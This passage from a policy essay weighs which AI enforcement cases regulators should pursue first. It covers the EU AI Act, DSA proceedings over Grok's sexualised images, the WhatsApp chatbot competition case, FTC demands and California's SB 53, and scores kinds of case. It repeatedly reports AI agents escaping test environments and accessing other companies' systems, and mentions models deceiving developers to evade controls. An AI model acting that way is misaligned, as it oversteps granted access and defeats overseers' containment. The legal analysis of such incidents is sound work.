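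The other possibility involves the Code of Practice. By signing it, both companies committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests checking whether they have done so. This resembles the FTC's first internet privacy case, in which GeoCities had broken its own promises. But the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, so a company that departs from it can still argue that it complied by other means.

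Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office already has the legal powers but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. His view is some evidence of what legislators intended. Scannell's view that legislators never envisaged agents escaping during tests is also plausible, and both could be right. Courts regularly apply a law to something its drafters did not foresee, as the Supreme Court did with Howey's citrus groves, but the law's wording must allow it.

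### Grok

In the first weeks of 2026, users of the social network X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, some of them of children. On 26 January the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X. It used the Digital Services Act because its powers over AI developers would not take effect for another six months.

The Act requires a very large platform to assess risks before launching any function likely to have a "critical impact" on them. The Commission is investigating whether X did so before it built Grok's image tools into the site, and whether it took adequate steps to reduce the risks. The Commission also widened an older investigation of X to cover X's move to a Grok-based system for recommending posts.

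X cannot plausibly argue that the law does not cover it. The first part of the case is also easy to prove, because it depends on whether X carried out an assessment before launch. The decision could establish that adding a chatbot to a platform requires a new assessment, which would matter to every large platform that has added one. But like the case over TikTok's recommendations, it could end with a ruling about procedure and leave open what a chatbot must refuse to produce.

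The reading would also affect chatbots that are not part of a social network. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI now has the same duty to assess risks. Researcher Lena-Maria Böswald, whose analysis Uuk summarises, sees the Digital Services Act as the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, and the AI Act as the law for the underlying model. She recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments.

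Other authorities are investigating the same images under other laws. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X in January over illegal content, under the Online Safety Act. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened one in February over personal data, under the GDPR. No authority's decision would bind the others, but companies will compare them, and the first decision will probably have influence well beyond the law it applies.

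### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Many companies use a paid interface to exchange messages with customers on WhatsApp, and some chatbot makers used it to offer their AI in the app. In October 2025 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, changed the interface's terms to exclude companies whose main product is a general-purpose chatbot. The change took full effect on 15 January 2026, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app.

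Italy's competition authority was already examining how Meta had placed Meta AI in WhatsApp. It added the new terms to that case in November, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend them during the investigation. The European Commission opened a case on 4 December, covering the European Economic Area except Italy. Brazil's authority, CADE, opened one in January after complaints from two chatbot makers, and also ordered a suspension. In February the Commission sent Meta formal charges and said it intended to impose interim measures.

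Interim measures are temporary orders an authority issues before deciding a case. To impose them, the Commission must show that the company has probably broken the law and that competition would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable damage. It has used this power very rarely. The argument for urgency is that people form habits quickly with a new product, so a ruling five years later would come too late for Meta AI's rivals, because most WhatsApp users would already be used to Meta AI. The FTC's loss against Meta over Instagram shows how much a market can change before a judge considers the case.

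The main legal question is how strict a test the authorities must meet. Under *Bronner*, the Austrian newspaper case, a dominant firm has to share what it built only if competitors cannot do without it. Chatbot makers could hardly show that, because people can also use a chatbot through its own app or website. But in February 2025 the Court of Justice limited *Bronner* in a case that also came from Italy's authority. Google had refused to allow another company's app for finding electric-car chargers on Android Auto, its system for car screens. The Court held that the strict test does not apply if the dominant firm developed its platform so that other companies could use it.

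WhatsApp's business interface seems to fit that description, since Meta built it for other companies and chatbot makers were using it. Meta replies that it designed the interface for businesses to serve their customers, that chatbots strain its systems, and that their makers have many other ways to find users. The outcome may depend on whether an authority describes the interface as open to businesses in general or only for customer service. Under the first description, excluding one kind of business looks like the abuse in the Android Auto case. Under the second, chatbot makers are asking for a new form of access.

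In March 2026 Meta offered to allow rival chatbots on WhatsApp in Europe for a year, for a fee. A high enough fee keeps rivals out as effectively as a ban. The offer could also remove the urgency of the case without producing a ruling. If the authorities accept some version of it, the lasting result may be a set of fees for access to WhatsApp, and the makers of other messaging apps would have to guess how far those fees applied to them.

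### The FTC's demands

The FTC is investigating some of the same incidents as the AI Office. By the end of September it had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents on safety incidents, according to press reports summarised by Bot Mutiny. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

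These are early steps. In 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a long demand for information about false statements ChatGPT had made about people, but two years later it had not brought a complaint. The FTC's rules have no exemption for testing, so it avoids the question the AI Office faces, but it still has to find an unfair or deceptive practice.

Deception is the easier theory for the FTC. A company that falsely tells the public it tests its models in secure conditions is in much the same position as GeoCities was. An unfairness claim would cover a company that had made no promises, but the FTC would have to show substantial harm to consumers, and the direct victims here were other organisations.

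The FTC's reasons for cancelling the Rytr order protect a company whose customers misuse its tool without its knowledge. They give less protection to a developer whose own agent caused harm during the developer's test, because no customer was involved. A complaint against such a developer could therefore establish who is responsible for an agent's conduct without contradicting the Rytr decision. A settlement might do the same in practice, without a judge having considered the question.

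### California's law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law aimed at the developers of the most advanced models. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours.

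The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So a developer may not have to report an agent that breaks into a company's computers but injures nobody. The first dispute over the definition would matter a great deal to developers, who must decide within days whether to file.

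The duty of developers to follow their own frameworks is already in dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The accusation is not an enforcement action, but it shows a weakness in the law. Developers write the rules that the attorney general enforces, so a vague framework is harder to break. A first case could decide whether ambiguity counts for or against the company that wrote the framework.

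The first ruling on escaped agents may come from a California court under a much older kind of law. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI's agents broke the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Because this is a private lawsuit, no regulator decides what to argue or whether to settle.

The table gives the main steps in each public case and adds the dispute over OpenAI's framework, which has no public case behind it.

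| Case | Trigger | Legal question | Stage | Chosen or driven by events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office's questionnaires (AI Act) | New powers; missing training-data summaries | What is a "sufficiently detailed" summary? What security must a developer have? | Requests sent from 24 August 2026 | Mostly chosen |
| OpenAI and Anthropic (AI Act) | Agents that left test environments | Do a developer's duties cover testing and unreleased models? | Commission assessing replies; formal proceedings reported as likely | Events |
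| X over Grok (Digital Services Act) | Sexualised images of real people | Does adding a chatbot require a new risk assessment? | Formal proceedings opened January 2026 | Events |
| Meta over WhatsApp (competition law; Italy, EU, Brazil) | New terms excluding rival chatbots | Can a dominant firm close a platform it had opened to others? | Suspension ordered in Italy and Brazil; EU charges February 2026; access offered for a fee in March | Mixed: Italy was already examining Meta AI |
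| OpenAI, Anthropic and others (FTC) | Safety incidents | Is poor containment, or a broken safety promise, unfair or deceptive? | Demands for documents and testimony, October 2026 | Events |
| OpenAI's framework (SB 53) | Watchdog's accusation over a coding model | Who bears the risk of an ambiguous framework? | Public accusation, February 2026 | Outsiders |

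## Which AI cases regulators should choose first

Most open AI cases began in response to events, and authorities with small staffs can add only a few of their own choosing. Earlier first cases suggest seven things to look for when selecting them.

### Seven criteria

A useful first case raises a question that many other companies will face, on facts that resemble theirs. The iTutorGroup settlement helped few other employers, because few set an explicit age limit in their hiring software.

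The law should also clearly cover the defendant and the activity. A court annulled Italy's fine against OpenAI over ChatGPT, and British judges have spent years on the fine against Clearview, without anyone deciding whether either company had broken the law. But what the law requires of the company should still be unsettled, or other companies will learn very little from the ruling.

Regulators should first choose cases where the defendant has the money and motive to contest them. Ooki DAO's members had a strong motive to stay out of court. Regulators should also choose cases that a court can decide before the product changes too much, as Facebook's had by the time of the FTC's trial.

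Other companies should be able to copy the remedy, which is easier if the order names specific steps. The FTC's order against LabMD did not. Finally, the authority should be able to bear a defeat. This was easier for the FCA, which tested 21 insurance policies, than for ASIC, which had a single case against Westpac.

These criteria conflict, so hardly any case will meet all seven. When a question matters to many companies, the regulator's opponents have strong reasons to appeal, and appeals take years.

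### Scoring six kinds of case

The table gives each kind of case 0, 1 or 2 points on each criterion, for a maximum of 14. No authority has published or adopted these scores. They are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could change most of them by a point.

| Kind of case | Question recurs | Typical facts | Law clearly applies | Defendant can contest | Quick ruling | Reusable remedy | Bearable loss | Total |
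|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking one's own published safety framework | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Late incident report | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Refusing or misleading an information request | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Generating sexual images without consent | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Inadequate reduction of systemic risk | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
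| Harm from an agent that escaped testing | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

A case over a company's own framework scores well mainly because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow what they publish. If the state lost because one framework was ambiguous, the ruling would concern that company's wording, and legislators could demand clearer frameworks. The remedy scores only 1 because an order to follow one company's framework does not transfer easily to a company with a different one. In the EU, where the Code of Practice is voluntary, the same case would score one point lower and tie with late reporting.

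Regulators can easily prove that a report was late by comparing two dates. It is harder to establish that the law required a report at all, since SB 53 defines incidents narrowly and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act's reporting duty covers tests. A ruling that it doesn't would leave European authorities relying on companies to report test incidents voluntarily.

Refusing an information request is a separate breach under the AI Act, so a company could be fined for a misleading answer even if its model were perfectly safe, as a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin points out in Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, Christoph explains, well below the limit for breaking the main duties. Few people doubt that companies must answer, so a case about a refusal would settle little. But if the AI Office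 lost because a court found its questions too broad, the ruling would limit every later investigation.

The EU added its new ban on sexual images to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. It covers AI systems that companies market for making sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. It also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The ban applies to those who use the systems as well.

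The score of 10 is a compromise between two very different cases. An app built to undress people in photographs would be an easy target, but its maker might well disappear instead of appealing, and the ruling would help few honest companies, so the case would lose one point for the defendant and one for recurrence, for a total of 8. A case against a large company whose general image tool had weak filters would gain a point and reach 11, because every maker of an image generator needs to know which safety measures are reasonable.

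Judges will have little legislative history to help them with that word. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Negotiators agreed on it by early May. The final text does specify that altering an existing picture doesn't count as manipulation if the change exposes no more of the person's intimate parts and doesn't alter any sexual activity shown.

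Inadequate reduction of systemic risk is the broadest of the six. The law clearly covers a developer that has released an advanced model in the EU, but a court would need years of technical evidence to decide whether its safeguards were good enough.

Escaped agents certainly raise a recurring question. In September, Google became the third large developer to disclose such an incident when it said that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, Soares reports. But a case about the escape itself scores nothing on the clarity of the law or the consequences of losing. A ruling that the AI Act does not cover testing would free every developer from the Act's rules during testing.

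In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that the Act's definition of putting an AI system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". He reads the Act as covering systems that a developer uses only inside the company, unless they exist solely for scientific research. An American developer that ran its tests in the United States could argue that it had not used the system in the Union. Pistillo calls the question open.

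### Changing the weights

The criteria need not have equal weights. An authority under pressure for an early result could count speed and a reusable remedy double, while one with patient leaders could ignore speed. The seven criteria also leave out how serious the harm is, so the last column of the next table adds it as an eighth criterion and counts it three times. Cases about images, systemic risk and escaped agents get 2 points for seriousness, those about frameworks and late reports get 1, and those about information requests get 0.

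| Kind of case | Equal weights | Speed and remedy doubled | Speed ignored | Seriousness added, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking one's own published safety framework | 12 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| Late incident report | 11 | 15 | 9 | 14 |
| Refusing or misleading an information request | 10 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Generating sexual images without consent | 10 | 13 | 9 | 16 |
| Inadequate reduction of systemic risk | 9 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
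| Harm from an agent that escaped testing | 6 | 7 | 6 | 12 |

Late reporting ranks first if an authority cares most about speed, and sexual images rank first if it cares most about serious harm. Information requests change rank the most, from a tie for second when speed matters most to last when serious harm matters most. The framework case always ranks first or second, but its lead is small. Under equal weights, changing a single score by one point could reorder the top four.

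The escaped-agent case does not beat the systemic-risk case on any criterion, including seriousness, so no set of weights can put it ahead. When one incident could support either case, an authority should base its case on the developer's risk assessment and use the escape as evidence. This advice would change if the Court of Justice ruled that the Act covers testing, because the escaped-agent case would then gain 2 points for clarity and probably 1 for how bearable a loss would be, bringing it level with the systemic-risk case at 9.

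### Other people's priorities

Most published proposals concern subjects or companies rather than test cases. Christoph wants the AI Office to visibly ask more questions of companies that did not sign the Code of Practice, as the Commission has already promised in its guidelines. Meta, the best-known of these companies, would then have to sign or face more scrutiny.

*EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes a choice between two traditions. One focuses mainly on discrimination, privacy and other fundamental rights, and the other on catastrophes such as AI-assisted weapons or loss of control. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover whether developers have considered fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament,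 hopes the AI Office will avoid "niche concerns" and follow the priorities of the Commission's platform regulators.

Lazaro Cabrera's warning fits the low score for escaped agents, the cases that get the biggest headlines. The table supports her less on fundamental rights, because its top three kinds of case concern promises, reports and answers. Much of the AI Act's protection for those rights has not yet taken effect. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) to the delay of the high-risk rules, though it notes that the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights survived. EDRi also criticizes the new image ban. Still, until December 2027 that ban is probably the most direct way to bring a fundamental-rights case under the Act.

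Academic researchers have drawn up questions for that later stage. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that the Act should at first be used to learn which measures work. Their priorities include finding out whether the Act will protect all the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights equally. They also ask how much weight authorities should give to the assessments that users of high-risk systems write about how that use affects people's rights. An authority could settle the second question with a test case soon after the rules take effect, because it can compare an assessment with what the system did.

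Others emphasise prevention, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The systemic-risk case suits that aim best because the duty applies before anyone gets hurt.

European data protection authorities have gone further than AI regulators in writing down how to choose cases. After a meeting in Vienna in April 2022, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) agreed to identify cross-border cases of strategic importance together and to support the authorities that pursue them. The EDPB's *Selection of Cases of Strategic Importance* (2022) sets out the criteria. These include a structural or recurring problem in several countries, especially one that raises a general question about interpreting the GDPR (SCC Online, 2022), and an overlap between data protection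 and other fields of law. The board also picked a first group of pilot cases. Its purpose was cooperation on important cases, which is not quite the same as finding the case that would produce the clearest ruling.

### Objections

Three of the four kinds of case that rank highest under equal weights depend on what a company wrote or reported. A ruling that a developer filed a report ten days late would not establish whether its model was safe. Many such cases would be what Callander and Clark call slam dunks.

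The objection is largely right about information requests but weaker for incident reports and frameworks. To rule that a report was late, a court must decide which incidents a company has to report and when the company knew enough to do so. A dispute over a framework may depend on whether a model's abilities had reached the level that triggers extra safeguards, which is a question of substance. Regulators should open a systemic-risk case alongside a procedural one and accept that the systemic-risk case will take much longer. Christoph observes that the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in the first year, but that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking for information and publishing findings. He offers no measurements, though the pattern is plausible.

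Choosing targets can also cause political conflict. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US government might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had with the Digital Markets Act. Stan also mentions the threat of tariffs. Waiting for complaints does not avoid this problem, because complainants have their own motives and most of the leading developers are American.

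An authority can reduce the risk by choosing the conduct first and then looking at every company that engages in it. For example, if the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over escaped agents but not against Google, it should explain how Google's incident differed. It should also publish its criteria for choosing cases but not a list of targets, since Brook and Cseres warn that a public agenda may prompt companies to hide evidence. Christoph's proposal to question non-signatories more closely deliberately treats companies unequally. That seems fair as long as the Commission judges every company's answers by the same standard and only asks non-signatories more questions.

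Victims of a dangerous model should not have to wait for a better test case, and regulators can stop the harm separately from settling the law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for cases against developers of general-purpose models, lets the European Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. The Commission must find an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and a prima facie breach of the AI Act, meaning that on first examination the developer appears to have broken it.

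Italy's experience with ChatGPT suggests that emergency orders can work, since OpenAI made changes within weeks of the ban, while a court later annulled the fine. But the Commission would still need a provision that the developer appears to have breached, so the same doubts about whether the Act covers testing would apply. An interim order would also act as a first case, because companies will treat its few hurried pages as the law if the Commission never issues a full decision.

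Guidance may be better than any case when the authority already knows the answer and many companies need it at once, such as how soon after discovering an incident a developer must report it. The European Commission prefers compliance dialogues with individual developers and expected to "intensify" them from August, according to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

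Published guidance reaches everyone, but it also takes staff time, and the Commission has already postponed some of it. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document that gave priority in 2026 to procedural rules for general-purpose models and postponed others, including the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk. Guidance also cannot bind a court. ASIC had told lenders what it thought the law required, but the judges in the Westpac case disagreed. An authority that is unsure of its reading should publish it first and then bring a case to test it.

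### Limiting the damage of an accidental case

Often the authority has no real choice because the incident is too serious to ignore. The Commission may be in that position now with the escaped agents, but it can still control what it decides in the case.

The Commission can start with the narrowest ground that would justify acting. Pistillo warns against confusing two issues: whether the EU AI Act covers a model that a company only uses internally, and what a developer must do before releasing a model that the Act will cover. The second issue is the narrower ground. The Commission could ask whether a developer's risk assessment for a model on sale in the EU had considered tests like the one that went wrong. If the escaped model was never on sale, the decision would have to explain how the test was part of developing a model that was on sale, and this would probably be the most contested point.

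The written decision should identify the facts it depends on and the questions it leaves open. A decision about an escaped agent might state that the developer already sold models in Europe, had given the agent a route to the internet, and had seen earlier warning signs. It might add that it does not decide what the Act requires of a company that sells nothing in the EU. Lawyers will still stretch the case to situations it does not cover, which is the penumbra problem that Schauer and Zeckhauser describe. But a company in one of those situations can cite the decision's stated limits to the authority.

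If the Commission relies on several breaches, it should give separate reasons and set a separate fine for each. The General Court annulled Intel's whole fine because it could not tell how much of it related to the part of the decision it upheld. Separate reasons and fines would let a finding of late reporting stand even if a court rejected all the Commission's findings on testing.

Regulators should gather evidence from beyond the incident. A regulator that has studied just one spectacular failure may mistake it for ordinary practice, or demand precautions that only that failure would justify. The AI Office has already asked leading developers about security, including whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape, according to Constantin. It can use the answers from companies with no known escape to describe normal containment. It has also set up a complaint tool, a whistleblower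 tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler, and these may bring in more typical cases.

The defendant in a first case needs a fair chance to argue back, because no other company can do so. The Commission has to allow at least 21 days for a written reply to its preliminary findings. For a new legal question it should allow considerably more, because a few extra weeks add little delay compared with an appeal. When a defendant does not appear, the authority can invite outside briefs and should avoid advertising the result as a precedent. The CFTC did advertise its Ooki DAO result that way.

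Settlements need limits too. If a developer offers commitments, the Commission can publish them and explain which questions they leave unanswered. Its procedural rules allow it to reopen a closed case if the commitments fail, if the developer gave misleading information, or if the risks from the model change significantly. An end date would go further by forcing officials to reconsider whether the terms make sense for newer models.

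A second case on different facts may clarify a rule more than any wording in the first. *Société Technique Minière* and *Grundig* together marked the limits of lawful distribution contracts more clearly than either could have alone. After a case about an escaped AI agent, a regulator could investigate a developer whose containment failed in a minor way despite serious precautions, and publish its reasons even if it found no breach.

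When a case is too unusual to narrow, the Commission can order the developer to fix the immediate danger, close the proceedings with a decision that explains why, and save its staff for a case with better facts. The developer would avoid a fine, and critics would call the Commission weak.
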